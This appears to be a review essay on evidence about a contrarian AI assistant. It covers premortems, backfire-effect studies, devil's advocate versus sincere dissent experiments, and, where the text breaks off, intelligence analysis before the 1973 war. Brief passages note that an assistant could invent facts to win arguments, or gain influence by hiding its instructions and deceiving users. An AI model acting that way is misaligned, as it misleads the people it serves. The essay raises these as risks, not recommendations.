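The premortem is a group procedure that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. Because everyone has been asked to find faults, a worried member can speak up without seeming disloyal.

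A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for an event they took to be certain, and that whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. Klein cited the study when he wrote that imagining an event as having already happened improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for it by 30%, but the experiments did not measure whether reasons were correct.

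In a more direct test in 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than alternatives such as listing its pros and cons. The students may have been overconfident at first, but the experiment does not show that the premortem led to a better plan or a more accurate view of it.

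### When counterarguments are hard to think of

Asking people to consider many opposing arguments can strengthen a bias instead of reducing it, as Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker showed in 2002. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned who had won, and listed either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely.

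Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task feels. Two alternatives come to mind easily, so it seems that things could well have gone differently. By the seventh or eighth, most people are struggling, and they take the struggle as a sign that there were few real alternatives. In a second experiment, everyone listed five alternatives, but some participants furrowed their brows while doing so, which made the task feel harder. Those participants showed more hindsight bias.

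The effect also occurs in judgements other than hindsight. In 2018, Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson pooled 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples of something before making a judgement. They found a medium-sized effect on average, although selective publication may have inflated it by up to a third. How easy or difficult the listing felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else also contributes.

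A failed search for objections can justify greater confidence, as it did for the car buyer, but only if objections to false beliefs are easier to find than objections to true ones. Almost anyone will run out before reaching ten objections, whatever the belief, so failing to reach ten is weak evidence that the belief is true.

### Whether a machine should supply the arguments

An assistant can produce ten counterarguments in seconds, and a 1996 experiment suggests that a long list is less persuasive to people who have to write it but not to people who only read it. Michaela Wänke, Herbert Bless and Barbara Biller asked people to write either three or seven arguments about public transport, then gave the lists to others to read. The writers were more persuaded when they had produced three arguments than when they had produced seven. The readers, who had not felt the effort, found the longer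 lists at least as persuasive as the shorter ones.

But arguments may persuade people less when someone else comes up with them. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had students improvise a talk in favour of a position while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers changed their own opinions more than the listeners did. People who invent arguments can choose the ones they find convincing, and they have no outside source to distrust. When an assistant supplies the arguments, the user can rebut them and discount their source, as already described.

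*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* comes closest to a direct comparison between thinking of opposing arguments and reading them. Its 251 participants read misinformation and then a retraction, after which some still held opinions based on the false claims. One group then explained why the opposite might be true, while another read arguments against the misinformation. Both methods helped, but reading the supplied arguments brought opinions much closer to where they had started and took less effort.

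This is encouraging for an assistant that argues, but a major limitation is that the participants had learned the false belief from the experimenters only minutes earlier, so they had little reason to defend it. Janis and King's results suggest that people who would otherwise resist are persuaded more by arguments they come up with themselves. An assistant could ask the user for one or two objections, which are easy to think of, and then add any important ones the user missed. Some AI systems already prompt reflection before they give an answer, but that alone doesn't show that combining the two steps works.

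### The interventions ranked

The experiments below are ordered by how strong their evidence is for a lasting reduction in confirmation bias. Good results on related errors count for less. This section omits semester-long courses because their strongest results concern other reasoning errors.

| Rank | Intervention | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Games with practice and personal feedback | Several experiments with follow-ups after 8 to 12 weeks, and one on a realistic new problem | The transfer study was not randomised, and the average effect of training across all biases is small |
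| 2 | A specific instruction to consider the opposite | The experiments of Lord and colleagues, with support from work on anchoring | Recent results are small or absent, and nobody has shown that the habit lasts |
| 3 | Accountability announced before people form a view | Experiments on first impressions and a broad review | It can encourage conformity or self-defence under other conditions |
| 4 | Videos and lectures about bias | A small reduction after eight weeks in Morewedge and colleagues | Videos had no effect on confirmation bias in three other studies |
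| 5 | The premortem | Lower confidence in a plan | No good evidence of more accurate judgements |
| 6 | A general request to be fair | None | It failed in the experiments that made considering the opposite famous |
| 7 | A demand for many counterarguments | None as a remedy | It can strengthen the original view |

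## Survey experiments on whether corrections backfire

Participants in the 1979 death penalty experiment read evidence on both sides and reported that their views had moved further apart. If people generally respond this way, an assistant that argues with its users would leave them more convinced of their existing views. Later survey experiments, some with thousands of participants, have mostly found that people move towards the evidence they read, though usually only a little.

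### What the 1979 experiment measured

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) used the term "biased assimilation" for each side's preference for the study it agreed with. They also concluded that this bias drives opposing groups further apart when both see the same mixed evidence. Their experiment is good evidence of the bias but weak evidence that people moved apart.

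*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read the result of an invented study on whether the death penalty deters crime and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their view. They then read how the study was done and what critics said about it, judged its quality, and rated the change in their view again. They repeated these steps with a study that had the opposite result. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated the other 1.8 points better. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points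 against it.

These are people's own reports of how much they had changed. Someone asked how a study affected her may use the answer to express what she thinks of the death penalty. A supporter at 6 on a seven-point scale could say that the evidence had strengthened her support, and then choose 6 again. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, did find a few people who moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one.

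The reports also depended on what the students had just read. After seeing only the result of the study against deterrence, supporters said it had made them 0.7 points less favourable to the death penalty. Once they had read the details and the critics' objections, they said the same study had made them 0.7 points more favourable.

The experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so nobody knows what supporters would have reported after reading something else. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got much the same result, with supporters reporting that they had moved 2.6 points in one direction and opponents 3.1 points in the other. But they also randomly assigned other people to read different mixtures of evidence. When they compared these groups, both supporters and opponents had moved towards the evidence they received.

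### Nyhan and Reifler's students

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) popularised the term "backfire effect". In its autumn 2005 experiment, 130 students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war at a campaign stop, citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some copies also described the Duelfer Report, which had found that just before the invasion Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that Iraq had possessed such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them before American troops arrived.

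The correction made no difference overall. But among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who had read it agreed with the statement, compared with 32% of those who had not. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people mentally argue against an unwelcome correction and end up with more reasons for their view than they started with.

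Doubling is a large effect, but the gap would have disappeared if four or five of the corrected conservatives had answered differently. The statement may also have contributed to the gap, because a conservative who has just read that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles might find the idea that Saddam hid them more relevant than someone who has not.

In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students, including a new version of the Iraq test with a simpler statement.

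| Claim that the story corrected | Group expected to resist | What the correction did in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement was 64%, compared with 32% without it |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (2006) | Conservatives | They became less likely to believe the claim |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement was 67%, compared with 36% without it |
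| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No clear effect |

A fifth test, on a claim about the war in Afghanistan from a Michael Moore film, showed no significant effect. Attributing the 2006 stories to Fox News or the *New York Times* also made no detectable difference, although participants could easily have overlooked the name at the top of the page.

When the Iraq result did not replicate, Nyhan and Reifler looked separately at students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, only eight of whom were conservatives. The correction did not work on those eight, and the review *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) treats this as another case of backfire. But the estimate just missed even the lenient 10% threshold for significance, so it shows at most that the correction failed.

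### Tests with thousands of people

The largest attempt to replicate the backfire effect was by Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected claims on 52 polarized issues of the kind on which backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. An account of the work quoted by Collins, in *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, adds that people shifted their views further when a correction suited their politics. Partisanship therefore affected the size of the shift but not its direction.

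According to Guess and Coppock, an earlier version of Wood and Porter's work found backfire in one of 36 tests. Chance alone would produce about that many, because if corrections had no effect, the usual 5% threshold would still give a significant result in the wrong direction about once in 40 tests.

Guess and Coppock's own experiments are closer to what a contrarian assistant does, because they gave people arguments and evidence for one side of a dispute, whether or not that side was right. Each participant had stated an opinion in an earlier survey.

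The first experiment took place in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw invented graphs suggesting that strict gun laws were associated with either less or more gun violence. Their views on specific gun policies hardly changed. But among people who had favoured stricter gun laws, evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws in general by about 8 percentage points.

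In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with watching one video on each side, watching two in favour of an increase raised the wage supporters wanted by $1.40 and the wage opponents wanted by $0.60. Watching two against an increase lowered the wage supporters wanted by $1.70 and the wage opponents wanted by $0.70.

The third experiment, with 686 people, expanded the death penalty study. Reading two reports that the penalty deters crime, rather than two that it does not, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents.

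Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and the other was close to zero. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that these averages cannot prove that nobody moved away from the evidence. If 90 people move two points towards the evidence and ten move two points away, the average still moves 1.6 points towards it. A minority like this would make people's answers more spread out, but Guess and Coppock found that the spread rarely increased. The exception was a pair of opposing videos on the minimum wage, where the increase could also mean that the videos persuaded some people more than others.

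Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, accepts the newer evidence, writing that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and that journalists and academics had made far too much of the 2010 results. He and Reifler had by then worked with Wood and Porter to test a correction of a statement by President Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported.

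### How measurement can create backfire

These results don't explain why several careful researchers found backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues think much of it may come from how experiments measure beliefs. They start with reliability, which is how consistently a person gives the same answer to a question when nothing has changed.

Suppose a man's settled belief in a false claim is 3 out of 10, but his answers range from 1 to 5 depending on his mood and how he reads the question. On the first day he happens to say 1. A correction then lowers his settled belief to 2, and three weeks later he says 2. His answer has risen from 1 to 2, so an experimenter would record a backfire even though the correction worked.

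People whose first answers were unusually low will often give higher ones the second time, because answers tend to move back toward a person's normal level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A control group that answers twice without seeing a correction can reveal it, since the same rise will appear there. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found only one study of backfire with such a control group. In that study of 315 adults, people who were already very favourable to vaccines became less so after a correction, and the researchers attributed this to regression to the mean.

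Regression to the mean cannot explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because they asked each student about each claim only once. They had a control group but did not measure students' beliefs beforehand. With so few conservatives, random assignment could easily have put more of the firm believers in the group that saw the correction. An unreliable question adds more random error, in either direction.

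Researchers are more likely to find a backfire effect by chance when they look at many subgroups. They have reported backfire among Republicans, among people worried about vaccine side effects, and among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. If a particular type of person were prone to backfire, the effect should keep appearing in that type, and so far it has not.

The review's counts fit this argument. It found that 81% of backfire effects came from studies that measured a belief with a single question. Backfire appeared in 37% of single-question measures but in only 8% of measures that combined several questions, which are usually more reliable.

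Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) then tested the explanation directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. These included the claims that women earn less because employers pay them less for the same job and that Marmite, the British spread, is mostly meat. Only some participants saw a correction after each rating, but all rated the claims again three weeks later.

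In the first experiment, 12.7% of ratings rose by at least two points among people who saw corrections, compared with 24.0% among people who saw none. Without the control group, the 12.7% would have looked like backfire. No single claim showed significantly more increases with a correction than without one. The second experiment, which unlike the first assigned people to the groups at random, had the same outcome.

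Claims with less reliable ratings tended to show more apparent backfire. The correlation was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variation in backfire between claims. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly were no more likely to show backfire. This is some evidence against the idea that people backfire to protect cherished beliefs, but it is limited because the comparison was between claims rather than people, and the researchers did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists.

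### Repeating a myth while correcting it

Nyhan and Reifler studied what researchers now call the worldview backfire effect, in which people supposedly defend a belief because a correction threatens their politics or values. The familiarity backfire effect would instead come from repeating the myth. Telling someone that apricot seeds do not cure cancer still links apricot seeds with curing cancer, and people are more inclined to believe statements that sound familiar. If they later remember the link but forget the "not", the correction will have spread the myth.

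Repetition alone increases belief. In the 2022 experiments, people who saw no corrections believed the false claims slightly more the second time they rated them. The evidence that corrections also increase belief by repeating the myth is poor. The first evidence came from an unpublished study of a leaflet about flu vaccine myths, which later researchers could not replicate. A meta-analysis of ten studies found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the myth and those that did not. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a test designed to make this effect as likely as possible, using a leaflet that listed myths and labelled them as myths but gave no facts to replace them. Even this leaflet did not backfire through familiarity.

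The most plausible exception is a correction of a myth that the audience has never heard. The first experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found a small backfire effect of this kind, but the paper as a whole gave it little support. Autry and Duarte also reported a backfire effect in 2021, after corrections of claims that readers had not seen before. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* got different results and suggests that the original corrections may simply have been odd. People usually deny something only when somebody has claimed it, so an unprompted denial may suggest that there was something to deny.

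A contrarian assistant argues against an opinion the user has just stated, so repeating the opinion can hardly make it more familiar. The greater danger is that the assistant may invent facts to support its side. Nobody would label them as false, and users may find them more believable the next time they come up.

### The remaining case for backfire

Some researchers still think the backfire effect is real under certain conditions, and most of their evidence concerns what people support or intend to do. In a 2014 study, correcting vaccine myths reduced the stated intention to vaccinate among people who liked vaccines least, and Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar result in 2015. However, *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) reports that a replication of the 2015 study with the same methods and questions found no backfire.

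*Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites other examples, including one in which Republicans became less supportive of climate policies after learning how climate change might affect health. It also offers an explanation that does not depend on anger or threatened values. Its mathematical model assumes that people want to express what they really think but also want to avoid looking extreme compared with others. In this model, learning other people's opinions can move the opinion a person expresses in the opposite direction.

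Newer studies also show signs of unintended effects. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* describes a replication in which a climate message somewhat reduced left-wing participants' intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways, though the researchers note that unreliable measurement could be responsible. In 2026, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reported experiments on short videos that teach viewers to recognise manipulation. Some viewers became less confident that they could detect it, or more willing to share some manipulative posts. The researchers call these small effects backfire, but they use the term more broadly here, because the videos did not correct a belief that the viewers held.

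A contrarian assistant will often oppose a plan or an opinion instead of a factual claim, so studies of intentions and attitudes are more relevant to it than studies of factual beliefs, such as those about Iraqi weapons. The results for intentions and attitudes are more mixed, but the best-controlled tests are still reassuring. Guess and Coppock measured attitudes to gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no group that moved clearly against the evidence. Someone who does become more confident after an objection may be responding reasonably to a weak one, as the car buyer was.

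### How long corrected beliefs last

In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs can last this long, even if corrections work, because the corrections wear off and most people who need them never see them.

In April 2011, President Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the rumour that he had been born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Nyhan points out that politicians and media on people's own side keep repeating the claims that suit them, while a correction usually appears once.

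The fading is not inevitable, since belief in the corrected claims was still much lower after three weeks in the 2022 experiments. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, concluded from 20 survey experiments that political information has small but lasting effects. Participants in such experiments may hear little more about the topic, whereas the rumours about Obama's birthplace continued.

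In the weeks before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A contrarian assistant could reach people who hold a false belief, because it is already talking to them, and it could raise the evidence again whenever the subject comes up. A survey that tests a single correction gives little indication of whether people would put up with the repetition.

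### Accepting a fact and keeping the opinion

People can also accept a correction without changing their opinion on the related issue. In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, opponents who read two reports in favour of deterrence scored about one point higher on belief in deterrence than those who read two reports against it. The two groups' support for the death penalty differed by only 0.2 points. Someone who thinks executions are wrong can believe that they prevent murders and still oppose them.

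Studies on other topics also show a gap between correcting facts and changing opinions. Nyhan and Reifler mention one in which correcting people's estimates of the number of immigrants in the United States had little effect on their views of immigration. In another, giving people a set of facts about welfare didn't change their policy preferences. Preferences did change in a blunter version, which asked people to guess how much of the national budget went to welfare and then immediately told them the right answer.

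Nyhan describes how people can keep an opinion after a correction, for example by blaming somebody else for the bad news or questioning whether the information is credible. This can be confirmation bias in interpretation, but not always, because most opinions do not depend on a single fact. Experimenters will therefore overestimate resistance if they count every unchanged opinion as resistance. If they ask only about the fact, they will miss people who have explained it away.

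### Respondents who cannot walk away

Surveys are a poor guide to the other forms of resistance. Nyhan and Reifler's students received course credit for taking part, which gave them a reason to read to the end. The news stories did not reply to anything the students had said. A student could also be annoyed by a correction, or decide the newspaper was biased, and still answer more accurately afterwards.

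Participants may also guess what the experimenters want. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment on corrected information in which almost all participants realised it was about updating their memory. Participants who want to help might then report less belief in the corrected information than they really have, which would make corrections look more effective and hide some backfire.

The most important difference between these sources and a contrarian assistant is that the sources were not known for disagreeing with their readers. A newspaper that corrects one claim about Iraq has not also disputed the reader's other opinions. After a few conversations, users of a contrarian assistant would expect objections and could close the app instead of reading them.

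## Group experiments with assigned and sincere dissenters

Long before chatbots, groups appointed people to disagree with them, so that everyone knew to expect objections. A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against a position regardless of its own view. The term comes from the Catholic official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who sincerely holds the minority view. Management researchers first tested whether assigned opposition works better than none, and psychologists later compared it with authentic dissent.

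### Critiques and counterplans

Suppose a bakery's managers plan to open a second shop. A devil's advocate attacks the plan, perhaps by pointing out that the new shop will take customers from the old one. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a rival plan on the opposite assumptions, such as selling to supermarkets, and the two sides then debate. A consensus group discusses the plan until everyone agrees. Some experiments include an "expert" condition, in which people receive one recommendation and no criticism of it.

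Several early experiments gave written criticism to people working alone, which is closer to using an assistant than a meeting is. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes one that Richard Cosier and colleagues published in 1978. In it, 108 business undergraduates made pricing and marketing decisions for a simulated shop over eight rounds. After the second round, some began to receive a plan, some a plan with a critique, and some a plan with a counterplan, while others received no planning advice. Students with the critique made more profit than those with the counterplan or the plan alone in all three simulated markets, and more than those with no advice in two of the three.

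In a companion experiment, 84 MBA students found conflicting advice more helpful than advice that mostly agreed, but their predictions were no more accurate with it.

In a later experiment by Charles Schwenk, students given both a critique and a counterplan did better than students given only the counterplan. His 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Cosier and Schwenk suggest that a critique leads people to re-examine the data, while two contradictory plans encourage them to pick one. If they are right, an assistant should look for faults in the user's view and argue for the opposite view only if the evidence supports it.

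### Decision quality in live groups

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in groups of MBA students discussing a business case. Management academics judged each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions.

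Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers, who used the methods more than once. Both kinds of opposition again led to better decisions than consensus, with no difference between them. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either kind of opposition produced better recommendations than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not.

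Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, studied groups that met in person and groups that communicated by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or expert advice. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, contradict the 1986 result more directly. Among their 25 groups, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer.

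*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), a review of 52 studies over fifty years, finds that experiments favour devil's advocacy while case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. The experiments deserve more weight here because the field studies Simko examined did not compare dialectical inquiry with other methods.

Plans that judges rate more highly may not work better in practice. A group told to attack assumptions will probably write more of them down, and judges may reward that. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) replaced the judges with a computerised business game. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research than the others, which Chanin and Simko count as better long-term planning, although a company can also spend too much on factories.

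### Satisfaction and acceptance

But the 1986 experiment also found that members of consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together. That willingness matters most for an assistant, since a user who doesn't want another conversation can stop using it.

Later experiments produced conflicting results on this drawback. Priem et al. (1995), in *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making*, expected that airing disagreement would strengthen a group's eventual agreement. Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, tested groups that worked online.

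| Experiment | Participants | Members' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | MBA students | Consensus groups were more satisfied, more accepting and keener to continue |
| Schweiger and colleagues | Middle managers | Consensus groups accepted their decisions more |
| Chanin and Simko | 16 groups of four students and 8 groups of four managers | Groups using either form of opposition were more satisfied with the method than consensus groups |
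| Priem et al. | 38 groups, half using dialectical inquiry and half consensus | Dialectical inquiry groups agreed more, accepted the decision more and were more satisfied with the group |
| Fjermestad | Online groups | Consensus groups accepted their decisions more and were more willing to work together again |

Chanin and Simko's result could easily be due to chance, since they had only four student groups and two manager groups for each method. The result from Priem et al. is harder to dismiss. Opposition evidently annoys some groups and not others, and these experiments don't show why. Lower acceptance of a plan isn't always bad, because people who have just heard its weaknesses may have good reason to be less enthusiastic.

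As the middle managers gained experience with the methods, they reacted better to them, made better decisions and took less time. Users might get used to a contrarian assistant in the same way, but they could also switch to a more agreeable one, an option the managers in the study didn't have.

Simko's dissertation tested dialectical exchange, a gentler procedure in which each half of a group argues for the other half's plan. In a business game, groups using it performed about as well as those using ordinary dialectical inquiry, and their members perceived less conflict. An assistant could similarly defend the user's view while she argues against it. Thinking up the objections herself may persuade her more than reading them.

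### Identical arguments from a sincere dissenter

None of these experiments shows whether assigning someone to dissent makes the dissent less effective. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her students at Berkeley tested this by keeping the arguments the same and changing only what people believed about the person making them. Nemeth describes the work in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

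In the first experiment, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone favoured less than $150,000. Each person then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, though the experimenters had written them all. In some groups, everyone appeared to agree. In others, one member argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

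Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position than the sincere-dissenter group did.

In Nemeth's comparison, the devil's advocate did worse than a sincere dissenter but may still have done better than no dissenter at all. The comparison therefore doesn't establish Nemeth's conclusion that a devil's advocate does the reverse of what people intend. The result is also compatible with the management experiments, because those mostly compared devil's advocates with consensus or a single expert's advice.

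Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked for a version of the devil's advocate role that would work as well as sincere dissent. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the experimenters' accomplice typed the same scripted objections each time. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. Participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

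Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, after sincere dissent than after any of the three versions of the devil's advocate, which did not differ significantly. In one version, the group knew that the devil's advocate believed what she argued, and she used the same words as the sincere dissenter. Asking her to play the role was apparently enough to remove the benefit, which is a problem for a contrarian assistant even when it is right.

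But one "sincere" dissenter was a set of prewritten messages and the other was an accomplice with a script, so their advantage came entirely from participants' belief that they were sincere. An assistant that hid its instructions might gain the same advantage by deceiving its users, at least until they noticed that it disagreed with everything.

### Genuine disagreement and the search for evidence

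Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, while Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey measured confirmation bias itself in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They asked 201 employees and managers individually which option they preferred in a decision, then used the answers to form groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then recorded how far each group sought information supporting its preferred option.

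Real disagreement prevented this one-sided search better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained an important part of the difference. People who feel sure of a choice have little reason to look for evidence against it.

Sincerity may not be the only cause, however. A member who really prefers another option will want information that supports it. If two people look for evidence on one side and a third looks on the other, the group can collect a fairly balanced set even if all three are biased. A devil's advocate drawn from a group that agrees has no such preference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore varied the dissenter's own preference as well as the group's beliefs about the dissenter, whereas Nemeth's scripts varied only those beliefs.

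Assigned and real disagreement can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation, the tendency to keep backing a losing choice, fell in groups whose members had disagreed at the start and that also used a devil's advocate. The role may make it easier for a real dissenter to speak. By analogy, a contrarian assistant might help a user who already has doubts more than one who has none.

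Dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. They divided the facts so that no member could identify the best candidate without hearing what the others knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Those that began in disagreement found the best candidate more often, even when no member had favoured that candidate at the start.

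Disagreement helped these groups share what they knew, and even an insincere assistant can supply missing facts, as the car buyer's did. Other benefits of disagreement require a group. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one challenger, even a wrong one, frees people from a unanimous majority, but a user alone with an assistant faces no such majority.

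### Why sincerity might help

Nemeth's preferred explanation is courage. Someone who disagrees with everyone else risks being disliked, so the others infer that she must have a reason. This fits the finding that the devil's advocate failed even when she believed her own arguments, because the experimenter's request gave her an excuse for disagreeing. But neither experiment varied the risk, and people typing to one another from behind partitions are unlikely to have seen much sign of it.

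An AI can't show this kind of courage because it has no friends or job to lose. Its maker may lose customers, but users are unlikely to admire the assistant for that. Because the AI is safe from retaliation, it could still be useful where junior staff are afraid to object. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in this situation.

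Another explanation is consistency. In an experiment by the psychologist Serge Moscovici, accomplices described blue slides as green. Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, a textbook chapter, reports that when they did so consistently, 32% of participants also called a slide green at least once. Far fewer did when the accomplices were inconsistent. Dissenters don't have to repeat the same answer every time to have influence, though. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a 1974 experiment in which accomplices only sometimes said "green". They had considerable influence when their answers depended on how bright the slide was, but none when their answers followed no obvious pattern.

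Consistency can't explain Nemeth's results, because the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocates used the same script. But consistency could still affect how people respond to an AI. If the bakery's owner decides against the second shop, a contrarian assistant will start arguing for it. Its answers follow a pattern, but one that depends on her opinion instead of the evidence. A corrective assistant wouldn't switch sides just because she did.

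A group with a devil's advocate may also feel that it has already considered the other side. The evidence for this is better, though indirect. In Nemeth's first experiment, participants who faced a devil's advocate defended their own position more than those who faced a sincere dissenter, and confidence contributed to the one-sided search that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured. Neither finding shows that people felt they had already considered the other side. The risk seems at least as great with an AI, since someone who has chosen a contrarian assistant can take that choice as proof of an open mind.

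Finally, people may not try as hard against an opponent who is only playing a part. Nemeth points out that nobody can persuade a role-player to change position. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, adds that a devil's advocate has no real incentive to win over the rest of the group, and that the group discounts insincere arguments. An AI could avoid part of this problem by conceding when the user answers an objection well. It would then have to stop being contrarian on that point, and the user would have to believe that her answer, not another instruction, had made it concede.

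## How intelligence agencies have institutionalized dissent

Intelligence agencies have tried to make disagreement part of their routine. Their analysts judge what foreign governments and armed groups will do, usually from incomplete evidence and sometimes from evidence that an enemy has planted. Some agencies have employed people to argue against those judgements, and others have told analysts to follow procedures meant to make them question their own conclusions.

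The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church's Promoter of the Faith, an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), in *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a history of Israel's version of the role, write that the Catholic office lasted nearly 400 years. Supporters of a candidate for sainthood had to answer the advocate's objections, a requirement that intelligence agencies have found harder to copy than the rest of the role.

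### The surprise of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. That day the CIA sent Secretary of State Henry Kissinger an assessment that war was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had started.

The CIA's analysts had seen both armies mobilise. They thought the troops were exercising or preparing to meet an Israeli attack, because neither president seemed likely to start a war he would lose. They also assumed that Egypt couldn't fight until it had rebuilt its air force, which would take years. Egypt planned instead to use Soviet surface-to-air missiles against Israel's aircraft.

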